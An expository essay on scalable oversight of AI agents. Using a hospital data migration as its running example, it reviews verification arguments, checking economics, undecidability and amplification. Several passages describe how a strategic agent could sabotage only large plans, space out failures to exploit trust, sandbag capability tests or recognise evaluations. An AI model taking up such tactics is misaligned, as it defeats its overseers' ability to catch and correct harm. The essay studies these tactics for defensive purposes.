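In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth gives the example of a contractor who sends him a big chunk of code. Tools for formally verifying code exist, but he argues that expressing what he wants in their language takes at least as much work as writing the code. He also imagines an AI giving him a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best one for him, given his long-term values. Even if every step were valid, he couldn't check the proof, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether its assumptions about them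 are right.

### Showing that no step is harmful

The ward schedule and the Jacobian counterexample both prove that something exists, whereas "this plan does no harm" is a claim that something doesn't exist. One harmful step refutes that claim, but it usually has no short proof. Similarly, if no five-night schedule for the wards is possible, nobody knows a general way to prove it with a proof that stays short as the number of wards grows.

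Christiano relies heavily on the claim that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, which is also part of the case for having a second AI system argue against a plan. He looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, whose contestants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking programs, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. He has asked sceptics for a security flaw that stays hard to confirm even after it is explained. Wentworth replies that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common. He adds that juries are notoriously unreliable, which suggests that ordinary people often can't tell when one lawyer has correctly pointed out a flaw in the other's case.

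Without a critic, the hospital's reviewer has to search. If each step could do harm only on its own, checking all 400 would settle the matter, but the reviewer has time for only 40. Suppose they pick the 40 at random and recognise any harmful step they examine. If the plan contains exactly one harmful step, they find it with probability 40/400, or 10%. If it contains k harmful steps, the probability of finding at least one is

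1 − C(400 − k, 40) / C(400, 40)

where C(n, 40) is the number of ways to choose 40 steps from n.

| Harmful steps in the plan | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 40 | 99% |

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong has good evidence that the plan isn't full of harmful steps, but very little evidence that it has none. To have a 95% chance of finding a single harmful step, they would have to check 380 steps. If the harm comes from combining two steps that are harmless on their own, the chance that the sample includes both is about 1%. If the reviewer recognises only half of the harmful steps they look at, their chance of catching a single one falls to 5%, and their chance of catching at least one of 40 harmful steps falls to 88%.

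Random sampling is a reasonable way to look for errors that recur, since an agent that misreads one drug code will probably misread others. It is a bad way to check whether the agent erases the old servers too early, because that is a single step that the sample could miss. The reviewer should deliberately select that step for review.

### Leike's case and Wentworth's reply

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in many areas of life. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they couldn't play well, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers judge people's work in far less time than the work takes. If they couldn't, Leike argues, promotions and firings would be essentially random.

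Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions. That figure is less impressive given that two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees may also agree because they share a blind spot. Leike claims only that the principle holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, which may not be the same as advancing science.

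He also lists exceptions. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Supplement makers can get away with leaving out the advertised ingredients because customers don't have the lab equipment to test for them. If a reviewer can't run code because it might be dangerous, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

When Leike used the signature example again in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), an audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round. Only someone with the secret key can produce one, but anyone can verify it, because cryptographers designed digital signatures to be easy to check.

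Wentworth thinks shopping supports the opposite conclusion. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house, he would usually find faults that he hadn't noticed but would have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to remove them. He expects the same problem with work that people delegate to AI.

One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* replied that Wentworth was attacking the wrong claim, because checking can be hard and still be easier than producing. The commenter argued that a hidden fault in a fridge counts against this claim only if building a better fridge would be easier than noticing the fault. In the same discussion, Wentworth said that a single hard-to-verify property is enough to block delegation if safety depends on it, and gave strategic deception as one candidate.

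I think these claims bear on different decisions.

When the hospital decides whether to use the agent at all, it should compare the time needed to check the agent's work with the time needed to do the work itself. The reviewer deciding whether to approve the plan has to consider whether they have enough time to check it. Even if planning the migration takes 10,000 hours and a full check takes only 1,000, a reviewer with 40 hours can't complete the check.

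### Plans selected to pass the check

A check that catches honest mistakes may fail on a plan that the agent selected because it would pass. Wentworth raised this problem in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a 2022 discussion of Leike's proposal to have AI systems do alignment research. He objected that selecting research that looks promising to a reviewer also selects research that fools the reviewer. He expects only an exponentially small fraction of the ten-page proposals that a reviewer would approve to be good, because being good is a further, complicated condition. Another commenter gave an example with invented numbers, in which 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct, so a random promising proposal has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct.

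Christiano replied that the same argument would apply to proposals by people. He preferred to ask whether a dishonest expert would find it easier to fool the reviewer or to do good work. He thinks fooling the reviewer is easier if the review is short, but that doing good work rapidly becomes easier if the review is long and includes well-informed critics who point out holes. Wentworth answered that human authors can observe their own thinking and so have grounds for trusting a proposal beyond how it looks. A reviewer who sees only an AI's output lacks those grounds.

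Leike agreed that people will eventually find it very difficult to tell good proposals from ones that only look good. He defended the weaker claim that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He also thought that rejecting good proposals matters much less than accepting bad ones, since developers can use more computation to generate more proposals.

But generating more proposals gives bad ones more chances to get through. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that learn from labelled examples to check reasoning. Such a checker can be accurate on reasoning that resembles its examples, but that accuracy is no longer guaranteed if a model keeps replacing the steps the checker rejects until something passes. The model gets many attempts, and the new ones may not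 resemble the examples. For instance, a checker that wrongly passes 1% of flawed plans has a 63% chance of passing at least one of 100 flawed plans, if its errors are independent.

Balcan and colleagues also define a stricter checker that, on most problems, accepts no flawed reasoning, however the model came up with it. This checker can require much more data to learn. For an ordinary checker, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate checkers, which is about 14 for a million candidates. If the learner sees only one random correct solution per problem, a strict checker that must also accept most correct solutions can need a number of examples that grows with the number of candidates itself. The number grows only with the logarithm if the learner sees every solution the checker has to accept. A hospital that approved only plans based on a few known templates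 would be using a similar check, and it would reject good plans that didn't fit.

Yudkowsky grants that people can train an AI to solve a problem if they can verify the solution, but he argues that otherwise the AI will learn to exploit flaws in their judgment. He imagines a foundation that is wrong about when advanced AI will arrive and holds an essay contest to find its mistakes. The judges keep awarding the prize to reassuring essays, so an AI trained on their decisions would learn to reassure them. Defenders of delegation reply that developers could instead judge how an agent changes its mind in response to evidence, and move gradually from short tasks to long ones. Developers would then have to make sure that the agent wasn't just pretending to reason well, which may be no easier than judging the essays.

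### Models that check their own proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models check mathematical proofs. The researchers gave 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 of the solutions. Human experts then marked each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect, counting a step as incorrect if it relied on an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient justification. They marked 58% of the steps correct.

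Each of the three models also marked its own solutions. On all but a few problems, a model marked a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues see some reason for optimism in this, because a checker may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks. But this is a low bar, because a model that marked every step as correct would agree with the experts on exactly the steps it had written correctly, and its two scores would be equal. To do better, it only has to catch more errors than it rejects correct steps.

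The weaker checkers among the 29 in the study marked nearly every step as correct. One accepted a general claim even though the proof covered only a single value. Checking ability roughly tracked the ability to solve hard problems, so an overseer may need some skill at producing proofs to check them. The three models caught errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions. Newer models are much better at mathematics, so these scores are out of date, but an overseer should still worry that stronger agents make errors that are harder to catch.

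When the open model gpt-oss-120B reasoned for longer, its score rose from 61 to 75 out of 100. But a majority vote among as many as 16 quick judgments by a smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, was barely better than a single judgment. If the same is true of people, the hospital's reviewer should examine 40 steps closely instead of having several colleagues skim all 400.

The study also shows that human checking can be slow. The experts spent more than 500 hours on the 200 solutions, including several rounds of review, an average of more than two and a half hours each. Gemini 2.5 Pro took up to 15 minutes to write one. Even if checking a proof takes less skill than writing it, a person may need ten times as long to check a proof as a machine needs to write it.

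### Why no checker works for every plan

Some kinds of checking are provably impossible. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, a migration script could run any program M and then delete the patient records. The script would delete the records if and only if M halts. A checker that could correctly classify every such script as harmful or harmless could therefore determine whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

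In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses this and related theorems to argue that no algorithm can certify highly capable AI systems as safe in general. Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025 to avoid the problem by restricting AI systems to finite configurations that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this helps with only one configuration at a time. An exhaustive search could in principle settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though it might take impossibly long, as it would for chess. But a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can settle such questions for all finite systems.

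Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safe self-modifying agent will still be safe after its next modification. On this view, adding a more capable supervisor doesn't help, because the supervisor would need checking too.

These theorems rule out a checker that is right about every system. But the hospital's reviewer has only one plan to judge, and can reject it if it is too hard to check. Wentworth points out that writing a program that halts is trivial, while verifying whether an arbitrary program halts is impossible. Christiano replied that if he asked for a program that halts and couldn't tell whether the one he got would halt, he would send it back. An overseer who approves only what they can prove harmless will never approve a harmful plan, but will reject some good ones. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricted checks of this kind exist, but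 considers them sacrifices that no future technique will make unnecessary.

The overseer rejects fewer good plans if the agent writes its plans to be checkable, and developers can train agents to write solutions that weaker readers can follow. For example, the overseer can easily see that a script will halt if it just copies each of two million records once. An agent can also supply a formal proof that its code never writes to the old servers, and a simple program can check the proof.

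The hospital could ask for a plan in which every loop has a fixed limit, the agent compares the two systems after copying each table, and a person must approve every deletion. It should refuse a step like "if anything fails, write a fix and run it", because approving it would mean approving any program the agent might write. The resulting migration would probably be slower and clumsier than the best one the agent could devise.

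## How trust determines the amount of checking

Checking a plan takes time, even when the agent wrote it to be easy to check, so the hospital has to decide how much checking is worth the time. If it trusts the agent almost completely, it may not need to check at all. As trust falls, the check has to get better, and eventually no check the hospital has time for is good enough.

### What a check is worth

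Suppose a plan is harmful with probability p. If the hospital approves the plan, it gains G if the plan is good and loses L if it is harmful. If it rejects the plan, it gains and loses nothing. Approving without a check is therefore worth, on average,

(1 − p)G − pL

A check costs c. It catches a harmful plan with probability d, the detection rate, and wrongly rejects a good plan with probability f. If the hospital approves every plan that passes, approving after a check is worth

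(1 − p)(1 − f)G − p(1 − d)L − c

Let G = 100, L = 10,000, c = 5 and f = 0.1, so one harmful plan cancels the gains from a hundred good ones. At p = 0.02, approving the plan unchecked has an expected value of 98 − 200 = −102, so the hospital should reject it rather than approve it unchecked, even though it is 98% likely to be good. A check that catches 90% of harmful plans raises the expected value to 88.2 − 20 − 5 = 63.2.

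| Chance that the plan is harmful | Value of approving unchecked | Value with a check that catches 90% | Detection rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89.9 | 83.9 | 0% |
| 1% | −1 | 74.1 | 16% |
| 2% | −102 | 63.2 | 58% |
| 5% | −405 | 30.5 | 84% |
| 10% | −910 | −24 | 92% |
| 50% | −4,950 | −460 | 99% |

With these numbers, the 90% check is worth running only when p is between about 0.17% and 7.8%. Below that range the check costs more than it saves, and above it even a plan that passes is too risky to approve.

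Trust, as defined earlier, concerns only the agent's aims, whereas p also includes honest mistakes. Suppose an honest agent's plans are harmful 1% of the time and a dishonest agent's plans are harmful 50% of the time. Then p = 2% corresponds to trust of about 98%, and p = 10% to trust of about 82%. That drop in trust raises the detection rate the hospital needs from 58% to 92%.

A wider capability gap lowers the detection rate the hospital can achieve. A check that catches 99% of harmful plans is good enough up to p = 45%, but one that catches half is good enough only up to p = 1.7%. If a more capable agent is also less trustworthy, the hospital needs a better check while its checks are getting worse.

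If the harm is in a single step, a reviewer who examines 40 of the 400 migration steps at random has a 10% chance of detecting it. If those 40 checks cost 5 in total, making them and approving the plan if it passes is worth −96.8 at p = 2%, only slightly better than approving it unchecked. Each additional check costs 0.125 and reduces the expected loss by 0.5, so if random checks are the only option, the reviewer should either examine all 400 steps or reject the plan. The reviewer has to examine at least 299 steps for approval to be better than rejection.

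Reducing the possible loss can help more than improving the check. If the hospital keeps the old servers running for a year, the loss from a failed migration might fall from 10,000 to 1,000. At p = 10%, the check would then need to catch only 24% of harmful plans.

A second check also helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. At p = 10%, approving a plan after it passes one check that catches 80% of harmful plans is worth −124. Requiring it to pass two such checks is worth 22.9, even though together they wrongly reject 19% of good plans. But AI checkers often make the same mistakes, so a second one may add much less.

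The result also depends on who bears the loss. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that automation keeps getting cheaper while verification still takes scarce human time, so it is increasingly rational for firms to deploy unverified work. Suppose patients bear 95% of the loss from a bad migration and the hospital bears the remaining 500. At p = 2%, approving unchecked is worth 88 to the hospital and checking first is worth 82.2. The hospital would skip the check, even though unchecked approval is worth −102 when the patients' losses are included.

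### When the agent expects the check

So far p has been a fixed number, but a dishonest agent can choose how often to submit a harmful plan, and its choice may depend on how often the hospital checks.

Suppose the agent gains 1 if a harmful plan gets through and loses 9 if the hospital catches it, perhaps because the hospital stops using the agent. The hospital checks a random share q of plans and catches 90% of the harmful ones it checks. The agent's average gain from submitting a harmful plan is then 1 − 9q. If the hospital checks more than one plan in nine, the agent loses on average by submitting harmful plans.

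If the hospital can commit to that rate, it faces no deliberate harm and its average payoff is about 98.3 per plan. But once harmful plans stop arriving, checks find nothing, and each one lowers the hospital's payoff by 15 on average, including the loss from good plans it wrongly rejects. The hospital is then tempted to stop checking, and an agent that expects this will start submitting harmful plans again.

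Without a commitment, the two sides reach a balance when the hospital checks one plan in nine and 0.17% of plans are harmful. At that rate of harm, the hospital does equally well whether or not it checks a plan, and it earns only about 83 per plan. A larger penalty would not make harmful plans rarer, because the hospital would check less until harm was again just common enough to make checking worthwhile.

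Saunders's proposal to combine very rare checks with an enormous penalty assumes that the overseer can commit to it. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, found that a similar idea works less well than it appears to. They studied a customer who can't see whether an AI provider used an expensive model or substituted a cheap one. The customer starts with a cheap, unreliable test, such as the length of the answer, and may then pay for a closer inspection.

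If the customer can inspect at random, no contract is optimal, because the customer can always lower the cost by inspecting slightly less often and promising a slightly larger payment for good results when they do. Saig and colleagues regard this as unrealistic. An optimal contract exists again if the customer can't commit to a probability of inspection, or if a provider can never earn more after an inspection than without one.

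They also show that the cost of inspection can cancel the whole benefit of delegating. In their example, the good model costs the provider 1 to run and is worth 2 to the customer, while the bad model costs nothing and is worth nothing. The customer can tell them apart only through an inspection that costs 1. After paying 1 for the work and 1 for the inspection, the customer gains nothing. If the customer could trust the provider, the deal would create a surplus of 1.

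An agent can also save the overseer work by narrowing the search. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies a decision-maker who has to choose one of several options and can ask a better-informed agent, which may lie. Suppose the hospital is choosing among 100 migration tools. One works and is worth 100, the others are worth nothing, and inspecting a tool costs 5. If the hospital searched alone, it would inspect about 50 tools on average, for about 250. If it instead lets the agent propose one tool and accepts it only if an inspection shows that it works, it pays 5. An agent that wants its proposal accepted has to name the working tool, whatever its own preferences.

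If inspection costs too much, this approach fails, and the hospital would do better to pick the option with the highest expected value without inspecting any. Hajiaghayi and colleagues proved that if asking the agent is free, the better of these two policies always achieves at least a third of what the best possible policy could. This guarantee holds even if the hospital doesn't know what the agent wants.

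However, the guarantee assumes that an inspection reveals an option's true value and that no option is worth less than zero, so the worst outcome is a wasted opportunity. A hospital meets neither condition if it could lose 10,000 on a plan whose flaw its reviewer can't recognise.

### Feigning less capability

An agent can lie about its aims by behaving as an honest agent would. It can also hide a skill by failing a test on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. But it can't convincingly claim a skill it lacks if the overseer asks for a demonstration. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a theory of oversight around this asymmetry. In the theory, an agent can pretend to be any type whose tests it could pass, so strong agents can imitate weak ones but not vice versa.

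In one example, an agent chooses an action that should match some fact about the world. The overseer's loss is the squared distance between the chosen action and the right action. A biased agent aims for a point at distance b from the right action. The overseer tests the agent and then decides which actions to permit.

If more capable agents are less biased, the overseer can do as well as one who knows each agent's capability and bias, by giving more freedom to agents that do well on the tests. A more capable agent wants that freedom, so it shows what it can do. A less capable, more biased agent can't fake a good result.

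If more capable agents are more biased, the overseer would like to restrict the strong ones most. But a strong agent can avoid those restrictions by deliberately failing the tests and getting the permissions meant for weak agents. The overseer can therefore do no better than offer every agent the same set of permitted actions, and testing doesn't help it decide which permissions to grant. Many AI safety researchers worry most about this second case.

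Bergemann and colleagues also consider a weak AI monitor overseeing a stronger agent. The monitor doesn't know the right action, but it can see the agent's bias, for example by reading its chain of thought. If the designer gives the monitor a suitable menu of reward schedules, the monitor will pick one that makes the agent choose the best action. This works even if the monitor has an unknown bias of its own. The result is encouraging, but it requires the monitor to read the agent's bias correctly and the agent to respond to rewards exactly as the theory assumes. Bergemann and colleagues describe their examples as deliberately stylised.

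### What a good record proves

If tests can't reveal an agent's aims, the hospital could start the agent on small plans and give it larger ones as its record improves. People usually build trust this way, but the method can miss deception.

Suppose the hospital has no record of the agent's work yet, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent is careful and honest, an 8% chance that it is careless, and a 2% chance that it is strategic. Careful agents cause harm by accident in 1% of plans and careless agents in 10%. A strategic agent behaves exactly like a careful agent on small plans but sabotages the first large plan.

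The agent then completes 50 small plans without harm. A careless agent would have only a 0.5% chance of doing this, so the hospital now puts the probability that the agent is careless below 0.1%. But the probability that the agent is strategic rises slightly, from 2% to 2.2%, because a strategic agent is as likely as a careful one to produce this record.

The first large plan therefore has about a 3.2% chance of being harmful. A hospital that treated the record as proof of good aims would estimate that chance at 1% and accept a check that catches only 16% of harmful plans, when it needs one that catches 74%.

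A strategic agent has good reason to wait for a large plan before sabotaging anything. Suppose sabotaging a small plan is worth 1 to it, sabotaging a large one is worth 1,000, and it will lose its job after either. It then does better by behaving well on the small plan, as long as it has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of later being given a large one.

The record would be more informative if the agent couldn't distinguish small plans from large ones. For instance, the hospital could stage a migration in which the agent seems to have access to real patient records. But a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as one of the limitations of the company's safety case and acknowledges that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

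AI overseers also check less when a partner has a good record. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) put language models in a game where four players each know one part of a password and need all four parts to escape. A player can pay one coin to check another part, or risk its life by entering the password without checking. Three players were copies of the model under test and the fourth was a script.

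When the scripted player was always right, four of the six models checked roughly 60% to 85% less than versions that had no memory of earlier games. GPT-5.1, for example, went from 2.8 checks per game to 0.4. This was sensible because the partner was reliable and checking cost coins. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked almost as often with memory as without it, and did badly. Nearly all of its deaths came from a rule that eliminated a random player when nobody entered a password.

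After failures, the models checked more again, but how much more depended on when the failures happened. Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its checks at a partner that failed twice in a row early on, but only 24%, about its default share, when the two failures were far apart. The partner was following a script that wasn't strategic, but a dishonest agent could exploit this pattern by spacing out its sabotage.

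### How a novice can choose between experts

Suppose the hospital asks a second agent about the plan, and the two agents disagree about whether to merge duplicate patient records before or after copying them. The reviewer doesn't know enough to settle the question, so has to decide which agent to believe. Philosophers have studied how non-experts should choose between human experts who disagree.

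John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a layperson can rationally believe an expert without having the expert's evidence or even being able to understand it. The layperson only needs good reason to think the expert has good reasons. Scientists depend on one another in the same way when no member of a large team could do the whole experiment alone.

Hardwig's argument helps less when experts disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between them: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their qualifications, the interests that might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

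A reviewer who can't judge the agents' arguments directly could still notice that one agent answers every objection while the other avoids them. Goldman thought this could be indirect evidence of expertise. But quick, confident answers may show only skill at debating, and language models produce fluent answers whether or not those answers are right.

Agreement among experts helps only if they reached their views at least partly independently. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever he says, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his own statement. Similarly, the hospital could mistakenly count ten copies of the same model as ten opinions.

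An AI system's qualifications are mostly test scores. These show what it can do but not whether it will do it honestly, and because of the asymmetry that Bergemann and colleagues describe, a low score may not even show what it can do. An AI system's interests are harder to identify than those of a surgeon paid per operation, because even its developers may not know what goals it learned.

Goldman considered past success especially useful because a novice can often confirm a prediction they could not have made. Anyone can see whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer said it would. The hospital can similarly check whether an agent's predictions about earlier migrations came true, but a strategic agent could make accurate predictions until a false one served its goals better.

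A more recent idea, peer prediction, uses the experts' predictions about each other. Qiu, Carroll and Allen illustrate it with a puzzle in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. If a circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3, how many times does it turn? The answer is four, though most people say three. The people who set this question for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, in 1982 also got it wrong.

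Someone who knows that the answer to a question is four can usually predict that most people will wrongly say three, but someone who believes it is three has no reason to expect anyone to say four. A novice can therefore judge who is more expert without working out the answer, by asking two people for their own answers and for predictions of each other's. If Alice correctly predicts Bob's answer and Bob fails to predict hers, she is probably the better expert.

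This assumes that Alice and Bob answer honestly, start from the same background beliefs and reason perfectly from what they know. Qiu and colleagues accept that oversight of AI could not rely on these assumptions. Simply rewarding each expert for predicting the other and for being unpredictable doesn't work, because Alice could predict Bob accurately and then give a random answer.

Qiu and colleagues suggest adding a third participant, Carol, who reads Alice's report and then predicts Bob's. Alice earns more if her report makes Carol's prediction more accurate, so she gains by revealing something that she and Bob know but Carol doesn't. She gains nothing by revealing something only she knows, because it won't help Carol predict Bob's report. The participants could also collude. Qiu and colleagues propose using a large and varied group to reduce both problems, although they regard this as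 a heuristic and not a robust solution.

Private knowledge is an especially serious problem for the hospital, which wants the agent to reveal things nobody else has noticed. Peer prediction is most useful when several agents are ahead of the reviewer in roughly the same way, and least useful when one agent is far ahead of everyone.

### When the agent should ask

The hospital could let the agent ask for a check when it thinks one is needed, instead of deciding in advance how often to check. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a two-player game. At each step, the agent either acts on its own ("play") or asks for oversight ("ask"). At the same time, the human either trusts the agent or oversees it. The human can change or stop the agent's action only if the agent asks and the human is overseeing.

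Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, an agent that gains by acting on its own can't make the human worse off by doing so. The first is that the game has a potential function, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a player's expected reward whenever that player alone changes their behaviour. A player's expected reward is then the potential plus a remainder that their own behaviour doesn't affect. Write V for a player's expected reward and U for the human's remainder, which can depend on what the agent does. If the agent switches from asking to playing at one step, then

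change in V(human) = change in V(agent) + change in U

The other condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that U doesn't fall when the agent asks less, meaning that the human doesn't benefit from interruptions for their own sake. If the agent gains from the switch, both terms on the right are at least zero, so the switch can't leave the human worse off.

The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe way of playing exists, there is one that uses the least oversight, and neither player can reduce the oversight further on their own without giving up safety. But the shared reward already ensures that what benefits one player benefits the other, and the hard part is making a real agent pursue that reward.

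Small differences between the players' rewards can add up over a long task. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, a switch that helps the agent can reduce the human's total discounted reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which both players discount each later step. At γ = 0.99, this is 400κ.

Overman and Bayati tested the method in a grid world where an agent had learned an efficient route. They then put lava in its way. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the route, and when overseeing it chose a random safe move. The agent learned to ask near the lava, and the human learned to oversee there. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the agent still reached its goal. The agent and the human each intervened about 28% of the time.

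They also used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant gets incomplete instructions, such as a request to place a first trade with no mention of what to buy. Two language models learned to coordinate on asking and overseeing at the risky points, but one was playing the human, so it is unclear how well people would learn this.

The method is useful against failures in which nobody intends harm, such as when a reviewer relies too heavily on the agent or has too many decisions to review. It offers little protection against an agent with other aims, which could choose to play.

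### When the overseer should hold back

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, also by Overman and Bayati, leaves less to the agent's goodwill. At each step, the agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One option is always a cautious default, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers then score each action, and the method adds up how far their scores differ from the scores they gave the default. It selects the action with the highest value of

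usefulness − λ × (total difference from the default)

A larger λ makes the choice more cautious. After each step, the method updates λ with the rule

new λ = old λ + η(loss − α)

where the loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, α is the rate of harm the overseer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5%, one harmful action raises λ by 0.95η, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.05η. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to undo the effect of one harmful action, which keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below 1 in 20.

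Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss converges to α or less, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof requires a default action that never does harm, overseers who always score other actions at least slightly differently from the default, and a reliable way to find out afterwards whether an action was harmful.

In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems. Sonnet had a 50% chance of being told to include a hidden vulnerability in the most thorough patch. The least thorough patch was the default. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the patches after seeing only four random files from each project.

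| Policy | Patches with a planted vulnerability | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Accept 5% harm | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Accept 25% harm | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always choose the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The weak overseers kept harm close to the chosen level, but with a 5% target, the method gained only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that separate the default from the unrestricted agent. It did better in a text adventure game with ethical choices, where a 15% target cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

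The hospital couldn't use this method for its most dangerous decisions. If each harmful plan loses 10,000, even a 1% rate of harm means an average loss of 100 per plan, as much as a good plan gains. The method is also adjusted using harm that has already happened, and the hospital can erase its old servers only once. A strategic agent could behave well on many minor plans and save its harmful action for the most damaging one. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions for those.

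### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI companies face a decision similar to the hospital's when they judge whether their own models are safe enough to use. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. Misalignment here means that a model's aims differ from what its developers intended, and the risk is the harm such a model could cause. Anthropic's previous rating was very low, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is. The company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment was low, and that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

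In October, three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but made no redactions.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

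In terms of the model above, Jurkovic and colleagues accepted a low p without much trust. An agent that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever its goals. But this reason for approval disappears as agents improve, and it depends on capability tests that a strong agent could deliberately fail. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes.

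The next month, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered another part of the report and drew on much more non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

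## Dividing the check among helpers

The hospital's reviewer could rely less on trusting the agent if someone closely examined all 400 steps of the migration plan instead of only 40. The obvious way to do this is amplification, in which an overseer splits a question among helpers and combines their answers. The reviewer might ask one helper whether every old drug code has a counterpart and another whether the backups work, then use their reports to decide on the whole plan.

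Organisations have long delegated work this way. AI makes it possible to use hundreds of helpers cheaply, and to train a new helper on the combined work of earlier ones.

### Training a model on the team's answers

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned delegation into a training method for tasks that no person can do or judge alone. It starts with a human and an untrained model, and runs four processes at once:

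1. The human receives a question and asks the model a series of smaller questions that would help. After seeing the model's replies, the human writes a final answer.
2. A second model learns to predict what the human does, both in choosing the smaller questions and in combining the replies.
3. The second model takes the human's place and works with copies of the first model to answer many more questions.
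4. The first model learns to give those answers directly, without splitting the question.

At first the model's replies are useless, so the human can answer only questions they could answer alone. The model learns to answer those. The human can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into parts the model can handle, and the model learns to answer those too. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for a human who answers questions with access to a model M. The method repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M), which improves as M does.

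Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle of 64 items. To find its position after 40 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 20, then where an item starting from there would be after 20 more. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that split the questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. That procedure was a fixed program, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show whether people can split real problems.

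### A tree of humans

If the training worked perfectly, the model would answer as though the human had consulted several copies of themselves, each of whom had consulted further copies, and so on. Christiano calls this idealised version HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". The copies form a tree, and if each person consults ten others, a tree with four levels below the top contains 11,111 people. If each works for an hour, the person at the top draws on more than five years of full-time work. Christiano hoped that a tree like this could become the universal overseer described earlier, which knows whatever the agent knows.

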